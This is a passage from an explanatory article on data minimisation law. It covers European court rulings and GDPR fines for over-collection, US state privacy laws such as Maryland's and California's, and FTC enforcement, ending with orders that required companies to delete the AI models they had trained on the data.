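The Austrian Supreme Court gave its final judgment on 26 November 2025, eleven years after Schrems started the case, and ordered Meta to give him full access to his data, as the trade news site PPC Land reports. The court also ordered Meta to stop showing him personalised advertising, according to *Austrian Supreme Court*, an account by noyb, the organisation Schrems founded.

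### When the duty begins

The principle that a controller may not collect data indiscriminately came from an earlier dispute in Latvia. In 2018 the country's tax authority asked the company behind a classified-advertising website for data about people selling cars there, including their phone numbers and the cars' chassis numbers. It wanted the data for advertisements from several weeks of that summer, and new data every month unless the company restored the authority's direct access. The company challenged the demand.

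In February 2022 the Court of Justice held (C-175/20) that the tax authority's request began the process of collecting data, so the GDPR's principles applied to the request itself. The authority could request only data that it needed for specific purposes, covering a period no longer than strictly necessary. Its aim of catching tax evaders did not exempt it from these principles, though legislators may restrict them by law under Article 23.

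Spain's Supreme Court took the same approach in 2026, ruling that requesting data counts as processing. On this view, an employer that asks job applicants for their medical history can break the rule even if they all refuse to answer. The controller therefore has to apply the test when it designs the form, and can't collect the answers first and delete the excess later.

A 2026 Hungarian decision about an employer confirms that controllers can't justify excessive collection by limiting who inside the organisation can see the data, as they sometimes try to do. Encrypting the data doesn't justify it either.

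### A ticket form, field by field

Suppose a railway uses one form to sell local day tickets, cheap seats on fast trains that only the named passenger may use, and berths on a night train. To apply these rulings, the railway should ask what the data in each field are for and whether something less intrusive would work as well.

A railway doesn't need a passenger's name for a local ticket, because an inspector can scan a code printed on it. It does need a name for a cheap seat, because a code alone would not stop people from buying up bargains and reselling them. Staff can check the name against an identity document on board, so the railway doesn't need a copy of the document.

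The title should be optional or absent for every ticket.

Whether the railway needs a customer's contact details depends on how it will use them. It doesn't need them to deliver a ticket, because it can let the customer download it. For a reserved seat, it can reasonably ask for an email address or a phone number so that it can warn the customer if the train is cancelled, but it doesn't need to require both. On a local line with a train every ten minutes, the warning has so little value that the railway would struggle to justify asking for either.

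A date of birth usually appears on such forms because of a youth fare. The railway only needs to know that the passenger is under 26, say, which a tick box can record. Asking for the full date doesn't prevent lying, because someone who would tick a false box would also type a false birthday, and the inspector has to check a card in both cases. The full date would be necessary only if the railway verified it automatically against another record, and then the railway would have to explain why the inspector's check was not good enough.

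CIT, an international association of railway companies, considers that a railway offering women-only sleeping compartments has to ask for passengers' gender when they book, and points out that the Court addressed this situation in *Mousse*. The booking form can wait to ask until someone chooses such a compartment, and should not ask passengers who book any other berth or travel by day.

The form should ask passengers who need assistance what help they need, with enough choices for staff to prepare. The answer will often reveal something about the person's health, so the railway also needs an exception under Article 9, such as explicit consent. This is the only part of the form where asking too little is a serious risk, because a vague answer could leave someone stranded on the platform.

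The railway needs card details to take the payment. Keeping the card number to speed up the next purchase serves a separate purpose, and the EDPB considers consent the only appropriate legal basis for it. The railway also doesn't need a home address unless it has something to post, such as a discount card.

### Whether "necessary" is too vague

Companies can object that nobody could have known all this in advance, and the history of the *Mousse* case partly supports them. The CNIL, whose job is to apply the GDPR, approved the compulsory title, and the courts took over four years to overturn its decision. Even after the Luxembourg judgment, all the parties went back to the Conseil d'État for guidance. The CNIL wanted criteria for re-examining the complaint. Mousse asked for guidelines, perhaps with a deadline. SNCF Connect wanted to know whether the ruling bound other companies, whether it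 could still ask night-train passengers for their title, and whether an optional field or a third choice would be lawful. The judges confirmed that an optional field would have met the requirements and left the CNIL to decide what to do about the complaint.

The outcome was more predictable than the delay suggests, because SNCF Connect had the decisive facts from the start. It could tell that a passenger with the wrong title got the same seat, and it apparently already wrote to customers without using titles. A firm can test any compulsory field by asking whether the service would change if a customer left the field blank or entered something false. If it wouldn't, the firm is unlikely to be able to show that the field is indispensable.

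Judges also tend to propose ordinary alternatives that a firm could think of without a lawyer, such as asking first or making a field optional. In a 2024 case about German investment funds (C-17/22 and C-18/22), some investors wanted the names and addresses of others who had invested through a trustee. The Court suggested that the fund could instead forward a message and let the recipients decide whether to reply.

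Whether data is necessary depends on the service. Gender is unnecessary for a day ticket but may be necessary for a berth in a women-only compartment. A fixed list of permitted data would be easier to apply, but it would need an entry for almost every service, and companies would be tempted to treat it as permission to collect everything on it.

The objection is much stronger when the dispute is about how much data a firm may use, or for how long. A delivery ends when the parcel arrives, but advertising has no natural end, and an advertiser can nearly always claim that a little more history would slightly improve its predictions. That makes "just as effectively" hard to apply. In *Schrems*, the Court relied on proportionality, under which a small gain can't justify unlimited storage, but it did not say whether three months or three years would be acceptable. Until judges or regulators set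 figures, the advertiser bears the uncertainty, because the accountability rule requires it to justify the period it chooses.

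## Fines and orders for over-collection in Europe and the United Kingdom

A supervisory authority that finds over-collection can fine the controller, order it to change its practices, or both. In 2025, France's CNIL issued 143 compliance orders and 83 sanctions, 78 of them fines, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026). Those figures cover all data protection breaches, not just over-collection.

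### From complaint to decision

Many cases begin with a complaint, which is free to make. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, people can complain where they live, where they work or where they think the breach took place. Associations can complain too, as Mousse did about train tickets. The authority must investigate to an appropriate extent. If it doesn't handle the complaint, or doesn't update the complainant within three months, they can take the authority to court.

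Authorities can also act without a complaint. The CNIL began investigating Amazon's French warehouses after press articles about them, although employees also complained, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024). Article 58(1) of the GDPR (EUR-Lex) lets an authority demand information, audit the controller, enter its premises and examine its equipment. The request for information is probably the most useful of these powers in over-collection cases, because the accountability rule requires the controller to explain why it needs each item. The authority then notifies the firm of the alleged breach, considers its reply and decides.

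If a firm operates in several EU countries, the data protection authority in the country of its main establishment takes the lead. It sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) settles the dispute with a binding decision, normally by a two-thirds majority. Most of the disputes that reached the EDPB were about the size of the penalty, according to *EDPB provides insights on GDPR fine calculations*, a commentary by the law firm Slaughter and May.

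### How authorities calculate a fine

Article 83 sets two upper limits on fines. The higher limit is €20 million or, for an undertaking, 4% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the basic principles in Article 5, including data minimisation, and of the rules on legal basis, consent and special categories of data. The lower limit, €10 million or 2% on the same basis, covers duties such as data protection by design.

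For a firm with a turnover of €2 billion, the cap is €80 million, because 4% of its turnover is more than €20 million. Any firm with a turnover of €500 million or less has a cap of €20 million, even if its turnover is only €1 million. If the €2 billion firm had broken only the design rule in Article 25, its cap would be 2%, or €40 million. Turnover is that of the whole undertaking, which can mean a corporate group, so a small subsidiary may face a cap based on its parent's sales. The corresponding limits in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* are £17.5 million or 4%, and £8.7 million or 2%.

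Fines rarely come near the cap, because they must be proportionate as well as effective and dissuasive. Under Article 83(2), an authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and how much damage they suffered. It must also consider whether the controller acted intentionally or negligently, what it did to limit the damage, whether it had broken the rules before, how well it cooperated, what kind of data was involved, and any money it made or saved through the breach. The number of people affected often counts towards a higher fine for over-collection, since an unnecessary compulsory field affects everyone who fills in the form. The fine may be lower if nobody has misused the data, because people may have suffered much less damage.

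In June 2023 the EDPB adopted a five-step method for calculating a fine from these factors. According to National Law Review's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines*, the authority identifies the processing operations, sets a starting amount, adjusts it for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, checks it against the legal maximum, and considers whether the result is effective, dissuasive and proportionate. The starting amount is up to 10% of the legal maximum for a breach of low seriousness, 10% to 20% for medium seriousness, and 20% to 100% for high seriousness. For the firm with €2 billion in turnover, the starting amount for a medium breach of the minimisation principle would be €8 million to €16 million.

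For a business with a turnover below €2 million, the fine for the same breach would start at €2 million to €4 million, which could exceed everything the business earns. The guidelines therefore let the authority reduce the starting amount to as little as 0.2% of its original value, or €4,000 to €8,000. This adjustment for size accounts for much of the wide variation in GDPR fines.

### Orders to stop, change or erase

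Under Article 58(2), authorities can also warn a controller about processing it is planning, reprimand it, or order it to comply in a particular way by a particular date. They can restrict or ban the processing and order the controller to erase data. They can impose a fine in addition to these measures or instead of them. Ignoring an order is itself a breach, subject to the higher cap on fines.

An order can cost more than a fine because a fine has a ceiling and the firm pays it once. If the firm with €2 billion in turnover earns €100 million a year from advertising based on its customers' browsing history, a ban on using that history could cost it several times the amount of a €16 million fine every year. An order to erase the data is even harder to recover from if the firm can't collect it again.

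Some authorities also attach a daily penalty to an order. When Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over its targeted advertising in 2021, it ordered the company to change the practice and set a penalty of €746,000 for each day of non-compliance. A year's delay would have cost about €272 million.

In principle, an order limited to excess data should be cheap to follow, because the controller never needed that data for its stated purpose. A web shop that deletes its subscribers' birthdays, for example, can still send its newsletter. Such orders become expensive when a firm has been using the excess data for something else, such as advertising, or can't separate it from the data it needs. Deutsche Wohnen couldn't separate the two, and its lawyers say that converting its archive cost more than four times the reduced fine.

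### Poste Italiane and one excess with several breaches

In spring 2024, two Italian payment apps, BancoPosta and PostePay, asked users for access to data on their phones to detect malicious software. The apps restricted services for anyone who refused. They belong to the Italian postal group Poste Italiane and its payments subsidiary Postepay. Italy's supervisory authority, the Garante, received 140 reports and 12 complaints, according to the business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

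On 17 April 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Poste Italiane €6.62 million and Postepay €5.88 million. It objected to the configuration of their fraud-prevention tool, ThreatMetrix, which collected more data than the purpose justified, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a public database maintained by the law firm CMS. The Garante also ordered the companies to stop the processing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority issued fines totalling EUR 12.5 million*.

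The Garante found breaches of seven GDPR articles, and one excessive collection can breach several of them. A controller breaches the data minimisation rule in Article 5 if it collects more than it needs to prevent fraud. The excess may also lack a legal basis under Article 6, since it isn't necessary and users can hardly consent freely to a prompt that blocks their payment app. Article 25 requires the controller to configure the tool to collect only what it needs. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis made in advance, for processing likely to pose a high risk to people. The assessment must examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, so a careful one would probably have caught the excess. Apostol reports in *Poste Italiane and Postepay Fined €12.5 Million for Illegally Processing Personal Data* that the Garante found no adequate assessment.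 The other breaches concerned information for users, contracts with processors, and security.

Collecting a smaller excess of data usually breaches fewer articles. The web shop's compulsory birthday field breaches Articles 5 and 25, but a newsletter is unlikely to pose the high risk that requires an impact assessment. If subscribers have validly consented, there may be no breach of Article 6 either.

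Under Article 83(3), the total fine for several breaches in the same or linked processing can't exceed the maximum for the most serious one. If the firm with €2 billion in turnover breached Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35 through one app, the separate caps would add up to €240 million, but the authority could fine it no more than €80 million. The additional breaches can still increase the fine up to that limit.

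Poste Italiane (2026) rejected the findings and said it would appeal to the Rome court. It said that it had accessed only technical data about customers' devices, and only to protect them from fraud and malware, as European payment rules require. It also argued that the Garante had missed its legal deadline. In February 2026 an administrative court had annulled a separate fine that Italy's competition authority had imposed over the same tool. The fraud-prevention defence justifies the purpose of the collection better than the amount of data, because a payment company's duty to prevent fraud doesn't make every reading from a customer's phone necessary. The competition ruling doesn't settle whether the data was necessary, because that case was about unfair commercial practices.

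### Employees' illnesses and scanner pauses

Employers collect a lot of information about people who can't easily refuse. Managers at a Nuremberg service centre of the clothing retailer H&M had been recording details of employees' private lives since at least 2014. After a holiday or sick leave, team leaders held "welcome back" talks and noted what employees had done on holiday, or their symptoms and diagnoses. Some managers also learned about employees' family problems and religious beliefs in casual conversation. Up to 50 managers could read the notes on a network drive, and the company used them, along with performance records, to make decisions about employees' jobs.

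Employees discovered the files in October 2019, when a configuration error opened the drive to the whole company for a few hours. Hamburg's data protection commissioner ordered H&M to freeze the contents of the drive, and the company handed over around 60 gigabytes of data. In October 2020 the commissioner fined H&M €35.3 million, counting its apology and its offer of compensation to staff in its favour. The case concerned more than data minimisation, because diagnoses and religious beliefs are special categories of data. H&M would have struggled to justify recording them in this way even if it had kept only a few lines on each person.

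The French case against Amazon France Logistique, Amazon's warehouse company, concerned data minimisation more directly. Warehouse workers carry scanners, and Amazon turned each scan into statistics on their quality, productivity and inactivity. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million. It held that three indicators had no valid legal basis. One flagged an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and the other two recorded pauses in scanning. The CNIL also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and statistics on every worker for 31 days. It reasoned that supervisors could help or reassign people using real-time data, and that weekly totals for each employee would be enough for appraisals and training.

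On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État cut Amazon's fine from €32 million to €15 million, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*. The judges considered all three indicators lawful. The fast-scan alert flagged possible errors without requiring anyone to work at a particular speed, and the idle-time indicator was triggered only after ten minutes. But they upheld the finding on data minimisation because Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days, which they called serious negligence.

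The 31-day retention period, though short by most standards, was too long here because the records followed thousands of workers through their shifts in such detail, and because Amazon, which had to justify the period, gave no adequate reason for it. The fine also reflected failures that Amazon did not contest, in its information for temporary workers and its video surveillance. The judges still treated the excessive retention as the main ground, which makes this one of the large fines based most directly on data minimisation.

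### Police Scotland and the contents of a phone

A woman who had made criminal allegations against a serving police officer voluntarily gave Police Scotland her phone, according to STV News' *Police fined £66,000 after sharing contents of victim's phone with alleged rapist*. The force extracted everything on it. The download came to 39,233 pages, over 10,000 of them images, and included private material unrelated to the investigation, according to LexisNexis' *ICO fines Police Scotland £66k and issues reprimand*.

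Police Scotland then put the unredacted contents into the papers for the officer's misconduct proceedings. On 14 June 2022 it gave them to the accused officer, his police federation representative and his solicitor. It recovered the officer's copy three days later and the others on 22 June. If officers had extracted only the relevant messages, the mistaken disclosure would have exposed far less.

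The ICO fined Police Scotland £66,000 and reprimanded it in a decision announced in March 2026. The regulator also criticised poor guidance for staff and a failure to report the breach within 72 hours (ICO, *Police Scotland fined £66k and reprimanded following serious data mishandling*, 2026). It did not say how much of the fine was for the extraction and how much for the disclosure.

Companies can't infer much about their own risk from that figure. The ICO reduced the fine because Police Scotland is a public body and a larger fine might have harmed public services. It also judged the extraction under Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which governs data processing for law enforcement and still uses the older requirement that data be "not excessive". The UK GDPR applied only to the later use and disclosure of the data in the misconduct proceedings. But under both sets of rules, the police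 needed a reason for taking each part of the phone's contents, and the woman's willingness to hand over the phone was not a sufficient reason.

### What a typical fine looks like

In March 2026 the Spanish authority fined a business €1,000 for demanding a full copy of the front of someone's identity card. The business was preparing an energy performance certificate and needed to confirm that the person had authorised it, but it did not need everything printed on the card to do so. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists the minimisation rule, Article 5(1)(c), as the only provision breached. This fine is the 2,723rd largest of the 3,050 in the database, where Poste Italiane's €6.62 million fine is the 56th largest.

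These proportions make the usual averages misleading. CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report 2026* (2026) counts 3,062 cases and about €6.11 billion in fines from 2018 to 1 March 2026. The average fine is €2.28 million, but a single €1.2 billion fine against Meta, for unlawfully sending data to the United States, accounts for almost a fifth of the total. Luxembourg's six fines in 2025 ranged from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). Some authorities don't publish their decisions, and CMS believes the real number of cases is much higher.

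CMS gives no total for data minimisation fines because it groups them with fines for breaching other general principles, such as purpose limitation. In industry and commerce, the sector with the most fines, 109 of 588 fall into that group, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Industry & Commerce* (2026). Fewer than 109 must have minimisation as the main violation, though it may be a secondary breach in cases that CMS files under another heading.

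The available cases suggest that most fines for over-collection alone are small and that the large ones are for several breaches. Hotels, restaurants and bars are often fined for cameras that break the rules on transparency and minimisation, and CMS describes fines in that sector as comparatively moderate. Large companies tend to collect too much as part of a bigger system, and an authority that investigates the system usually also finds a missing legal basis, poor information for the people whose data is collected, or weak security. The Conseil d'État ruled in the Amazon warehouse case that the CNIL doesn't have to explain how it calculates its fines, so outsiders often can't tell how much of a large fine is for breaching minimisation.

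### The €746 million fine that a court annulled

Amazon's fine in Luxembourg was for years one of the largest under the GDPR. It concerned the legal basis for targeted advertising and the information Amazon gave users, not data minimisation, but the reasons it failed apply to any GDPR fine.

A lower court upheld the decision in full in March 2025, but Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled it on 12 March 2026. The judges agreed that Amazon could not rely on legitimate interest for the advertising and had not informed people properly. According to Paperjam's *€746m fine CNPD decision against Amazon overturned* (2026), they faulted the regulator, the CNPD, for not examining whether Amazon acted intentionally or negligently, and for imposing the fine almost automatically, without considering whether another measure would be more suitable.

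The requirement to examine fault comes from two judgments that the EU Court of Justice gave on the same day in December 2023, one of them Deutsche Wohnen. The CNPD had made its decision more than two years earlier, but the judgments still bound it because they explain what the GDPR has meant since it took effect (PPC Land, *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator*, 2026). Any fine set before December 2023 without considering fault is open to the same challenge if it is still under appeal.

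News agencies, including Reuters in *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026), reported the ruling as a victory for Amazon. The CNPD (2026) stressed that the court had endorsed its analysis almost entirely and that Amazon had already changed its practices. Amazon now relies on users' consent for the advertising, so the order achieved its aim even though the court annulled the fine. The CNPD must now decide whether to impose a new fine.

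The annulment also affects the totals that law firms publish each year. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) put all GDPR fines at €7.1 billion in January 2026, about €1 billion more than CMS's total. Most of the difference is probably Amazon's €746 million fine, which DLA Piper still counted and CMS has since removed from its ranking.

Courts sometimes uphold large fines. The Conseil d'État upheld the CNIL's €40 million fine against the advertising company Criteo, according to PPC Land's *France's top court upholds Criteo's €40M GDPR fine*. Fault can also be fairly easy to prove. In the warehouse case, the French judges found that Amazon could not have been unaware that keeping so much data for 31 days was unlawful, which was enough to establish negligence. A regulator has an even stronger case if it has already warned the company, as Berlin's commissioner had warned Deutsche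 Wohnen.

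## Data minimisation in United States law

The United States has no general federal privacy statute, so no single rule like Article 5 of the GDPR covers every American company. Federal laws protect particular kinds of data. Hospitals and health insurers, for example, must try to limit the patient information they use, disclose or request to the minimum necessary, except when they share it for treatment. For most other data, limits come from state laws and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency.

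This was still the case in early December 2026. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) quotes a director of the privacy association IAPP, who in September called the chance of a law passing that year "vanishingly small". The latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, went to a House committee in April, and LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) still listed it there in late August. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

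States have filled part of the gap. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that 22 states have privacy laws. According to Quinlan, new laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027 and in Vermont in 2028.

### Disclosed purposes and requested products

Most state privacy laws follow Virginia's, which limits a firm to data that are adequate, relevant and reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed to consumers. The wording is close to the GDPR's, but the effect is weaker because a firm can usually widen what it may collect by adding "advertising and analytics" to its privacy policy. The GDPR requires each purpose to be specific and to have a legal basis.

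Other laws limit data collection to what is needed for the product the customer asked for, so a firm can't collect more by rewriting its privacy policy. Washington's 2023 law on consumer health data takes this approach but makes an exception for consent, while Maryland's law is stricter.

The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act took effect on 1 October 2025 and applies to processing from 1 April 2026, according to Revision Legal's *Maryland Online Data Privacy Act Consumer Guide*. A firm may collect ordinary personal data only if it is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to supply a specific product or service the consumer requested. It may collect, process or share sensitive data, including precise location, health data and data revealing religion or sexual orientation, only if doing so is "strictly necessary" for that product or service. It may not sell sensitive data at all. Manatt's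 *Now in Effect* points out that the strict standard applies even if the consumer consents, which is the sharpest difference from other American laws.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Data Privacy Act* (2026) also requires a firm to get the consumer's consent before putting personal data to a new use, unless that use is compatible with the purposes the firm disclosed or reasonably necessary for them. So for ordinary data, the product limits collection, while disclosure and consent largely govern later use. For sensitive data, the product limits both collection and later use.

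California's rule lies between these two models. Voters approved section 1798.100(c) of the state's Civil Code, part of the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2020, and it took effect in 2023. It requires a business's collection, use, retention and sharing of personal information to be "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to the purposes for which it collected the information, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. On its own this could be a disclosed-purpose rule, but the state's regulations make it stricter by requiring the purpose to match what an average consumer would reasonably expect. Regulators judge those expectations from the consumer's relationship with the business, the type of data, how the business obtained it, how clear its disclosures were and whether consumers could tell that other companies were involved. A business needs consent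 for any purpose that fails this test.

Maryland's act covers people as consumers but not as employees, so a dispute like the one over Amazon's French warehouses would fall outside it. California's law has covered employees fully since 2023.

### A flashlight app in two states

In 2013 the FTC brought a case against the maker of Brightest Flashlight, a free app that people had downloaded tens of millions of times. The app sent users' precise location to advertising networks, but its privacy policy didn't disclose this.

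In a state where the rule depends only on disclosure, the developer could solve much of the problem by describing the advertising in its policy, although most of these laws also require consent for precise location because they class it as sensitive. In California, the developer would need consent even if its policy described the advertising, because people using a flashlight don't expect an advertiser to learn where they are. It would also have to limit itself to the minimum information the advertising needs. If the ads are for shops in the user's town, the town is probably enough. A California user can also tell the developer to use sensitive information only as the service requires. The business is still legal if the developer meets these requirements.

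Under Maryland's privacy act, a torch app may not collect a phone's precise location, even if the user taps "agree", because the torch works without it and the collection is therefore not strictly necessary. Selling the location would be a second violation. The act counts location as precise when it places someone within a radius of 1,750 feet, so a record of the user's town is ordinary personal data. The developer couldn't collect that either, because the torch doesn't need it.

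The developer might respond by adding a feature that turns the light on at sunset, so that some location data would serve something the customer had asked for. Sunset times barely differ across a town, however, so the feature would justify recording the user's town but not their street. Features that few users want and that exist mainly to justify collecting data are harder cases. The Maryland Attorney General's *Data Privacy in Maryland* tells businesses to judge necessity by how a reasonable consumer would expect them to use the data, which should rule out the most obvious pretexts.

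Small developers may escape both laws. Maryland's applies to firms that handled the data of at least 35,000 residents in the previous year, or 10,000 if they made more than 20% of their revenue from selling personal data. An app funded by selling location data would reach the second threshold fairly quickly. Under the act's exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act*, firms may still process data to prevent fraud, investigate security incidents and carry out some internal operations that consumers would expect, as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

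### California's cases

Two bodies enforce the CCPA. The attorney general can sue, and the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy, can impose fines itself.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's first significant penalty over excess data came in March 2025, when American Honda agreed to pay $632,500. Honda required Californians who wanted it to stop selling or sharing their data to give their name, address, email address and phone number, although it generally needed only two pieces of information to find someone in its records. The regulations let firms verify people's identity before disclosing or deleting their data, but not before honouring an opt-out, because an opt-out carries little risk if the wrong person requests it. The agency counted 119 people whom Honda had asked for too much information and 34 others whose requests it had refused or obstructed. At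 $2,500 a person, these violations made up $382,500 of the fine. The rest was for a cookie banner that made it harder to refuse tracking than to accept it, and for missing contracts with advertising companies.

In May 2025 the clothing retailer Todd Snyder paid $345,178 in a case that also involved excessive demands for data. In August 2026 the agency acted against an Iowa data broker that, according to Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker*, had required unnecessary information from people trying to opt out. These cases are small, but they penalise an especially perverse form of over-collection, in which people must hand over more data to limit the use of what a company already has.

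Healthline, a health information website, agreed in July 2025 to pay $1.55 million to settle with the attorney general. It had shared the titles of articles people read with advertisers, including some that suggested the reader had just been diagnosed with a condition such as HIV. The attorney general alleged that this broke the purpose limitation rule, because readers wouldn't expect a health site to use their reading this way, and that Healthline's opt-outs didn't work. The settlement bars Healthline from sharing titles that reveal a diagnosis.

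The largest California case so far to centre on data minimisation is against General Motors (GM). GM sells OnStar, an in-car service that includes emergency help, and offered a feature called Smart Driver. According to Hunton's *California AG Announces Record $12.75M Settlement with GM*, the attorney general said GM sold names, contact details, precise location, and records of speed, hard braking and rapid acceleration. The buyers were LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk, brokers that supply insurers. The sales ran from 2020 to 2024, according to CyberInsider's *California hits GM with record $12.75M fine for selling driver location data*.

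On 8 May 2026 GM agreed to pay $12.75 million, then the largest CCPA penalty, to settle claims over its sale of driving and location data, subject to court approval. GM had kept the data long after it needed them to run OnStar and then sold them, although its privacy policy said it did not sell such data. White & Case's *California announces landmark US $12.75 million CCPA settlement with General Motors* reports that GM made about $20 million nationwide from the sales. Under the settlement GM must not sell data to consumer reporting agencies for five years and must delete some of the data it retained, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Unpacking California's Record CCPA Settlement With GM Over Connected Vehicle Data Sales* (2026).

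The California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026) calls the GM settlement the state's "first data minimization case". That is fair if it refers to the general principle in section 1798.100(c), since the earlier Honda case also penalised excess collection, but mainly under the detailed rules for privacy requests. DLA Piper's *California's GM Settlement* (2026) calls minimisation one of the "most articulated and least enforced" principles in privacy law, which fits the American record better than the European one.

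Retention was central to the GM case. If GM had deleted the data from each trip once OnStar no longer needed it, it would have had far less to sell. Akin's *California Announces Largest CCPA Penalty to Date* advises firms to review and update their disclosures before reusing old datasets for AI or analytics. In California an updated notice may not be enough, because the new use also has to be one that consumers would expect or agree to.

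The other big California cases of 2026 were mostly about opt-outs. Lyft agreed in October to pay $1.8 million because its app offered no way to refuse the sale of data, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). FedEx agreed in November to pay almost $3 million for sharing website visitors' data with advertisers without notice or a chance to opt out, according to Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*. CalPrivacy announced a $1.55 million fine against Hertz a week later in *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). Opt-out failures are easier to prove than excessive retention, since an investigator can test a website from outside but needs internal records to find out how long a company keeps data and why.

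### Maryland has a strict rule and one privacy lawyer

Maryland doesn't appear to have brought a case under its act yet. Only the state's attorney general can do so, because consumers have no right to sue under the act. Penalties can reach $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for each repeat violation.

The Maryland Attorney General's *OAG Privacy Legislation Enforcement Status Report* (2025), written a month before the state's privacy act took effect, says the legislature provided no extra money for enforcement. The consumer protection division had no technologists and only one lawyer with the necessary privacy expertise, who could work on the act only part-time. It expected to start few or no investigations on its own initiative. Connecticut, a smaller state, had six privacy lawyers and a technical expert. The report also says that privacy violations happen inside company networks where customers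 can't see them, so an office that waits for complaints will miss many of them. A 2026 bill would have set up a data protection division in the attorney general's office, but the last step recorded in LegiScan's *MD SB564* (2026) is its referral to a House committee on 8 April.

In August 2026, twelve civil rights and privacy groups tried to prompt a first case with a complaint accusing Penlink, Thomson Reuters, Flock Safety and other companies of collecting Marylanders' location data, some of it from licence plate readers, and selling it to law enforcement. *Privacy advocates call on Maryland to investigate data brokers* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reports that Penlink and Thomson Reuters deny breaking the law and that the attorney general's office declined to comment. The complaint would make a good test, because nobody driving past a camera has requested a product from the company that records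 the plate. Until the state acts on this complaint or a similar one, the reach of "strictly necessary" remains uncertain, as Bloomberg Government's *Maryland Privacy Crackdown Raises Bar for Disclosure Compliance* also notes.

Maryland has joined a bigger case over the same kind of driver data. In October 2026 GM agreed to pay $220 million to settle the claims of 36 attorneys general, and Maryland's share is $7.33 million, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. The new act probably mattered little, because it doesn't apply to processing before April 2026. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. The settlement is therefore only about $21 per driver, but it is eleven times what GM reportedly earned from the data. GM must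 now get express consent before it collects or discloses driving and location data.

### Unfair practices and the children's rule

The FTC has no minimisation statute to enforce, so it relies mostly on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. Because this test is based on harm rather than on what the controller needs, as the GDPR's necessity test is, the FTC has to explain how the excess data hurts people. It generally can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, though it can seek penalties if the company later violates an order.

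Blackbaud sells fundraising and administration software to charities, schools and hospitals. In 2020 an intruder spent about three months in its systems and took data on millions of people. The company had kept the data of former customers, and even of organisations that had only considered buying its software, for years longer than it needed. In 2024 the FTC alleged for the first time that keeping data too long was an unfair practice in its own right. Its order required Blackbaud to delete data it no longer needed and to publish a retention schedule. The breach made the injury easy to show, and the FTC would have a harder argument against a company that had kept data too long but not lost any.

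The FTC has come closest to making that argument in its cases against companies that trade in location data. In January 2024 it acted against X-Mode, which sold location data from phone apps that could reveal visits to clinics and places of worship. It also acted that month against InMarket, an advertising company that kept location records for five years, a period the FTC treated as unfair because it increased the risk of exposure and misuse. In December 2024 it acted against Mobilewalla, which had collected location data from online advertising auctions and kept them for purposes unrelated to buying an ad. The injury in these cases was the risk to people whose movements the records exposed.

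For children's data, the FTC's rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act bars online services from making a child disclose more than an activity reasonably requires, and from keeping data longer than is reasonably necessary. Amazon paid a $25 million fine in 2023 over its voice assistant, Alexa. It had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and had sometimes kept the written transcripts even then. Amazon said it needed the recordings partly to improve speech recognition. The government argued that training an algorithm didn't justify keeping a child's voice recordings forever, and the order barred Amazon from building or improving its products with data it had to delete.

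The FTC has continued this work since its leadership changed in January 2025. Amendments to the children's rule, which companies had to follow from April 2026, explicitly prohibit indefinite retention and require a written retention policy. In December 2025 the agency required Illuminate Education, a school software company that had exposed the data of about ten million students, to delete data it didn't need. In January 2026 it finalised its own GM order, which prohibits GM and OnStar from sharing certain data with consumer reporting agencies (Quartz, 2026).

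### Orders to destroy a model

Deleting data has little effect on a company that has already used them to train a model, because the company can still benefit from the model. A model deletion order removes that benefit by requiring the company to delete the model too.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition without their agreement, although the feature was on by default for most of them and they couldn't turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, and had combined millions of faces from users' pictures with public datasets to develop face recognition that it sold to businesses. The FTC's order made Everalbum delete the photos and videos of people who had closed their accounts, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent,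 and any models or algorithms it had developed even partly with users' images.

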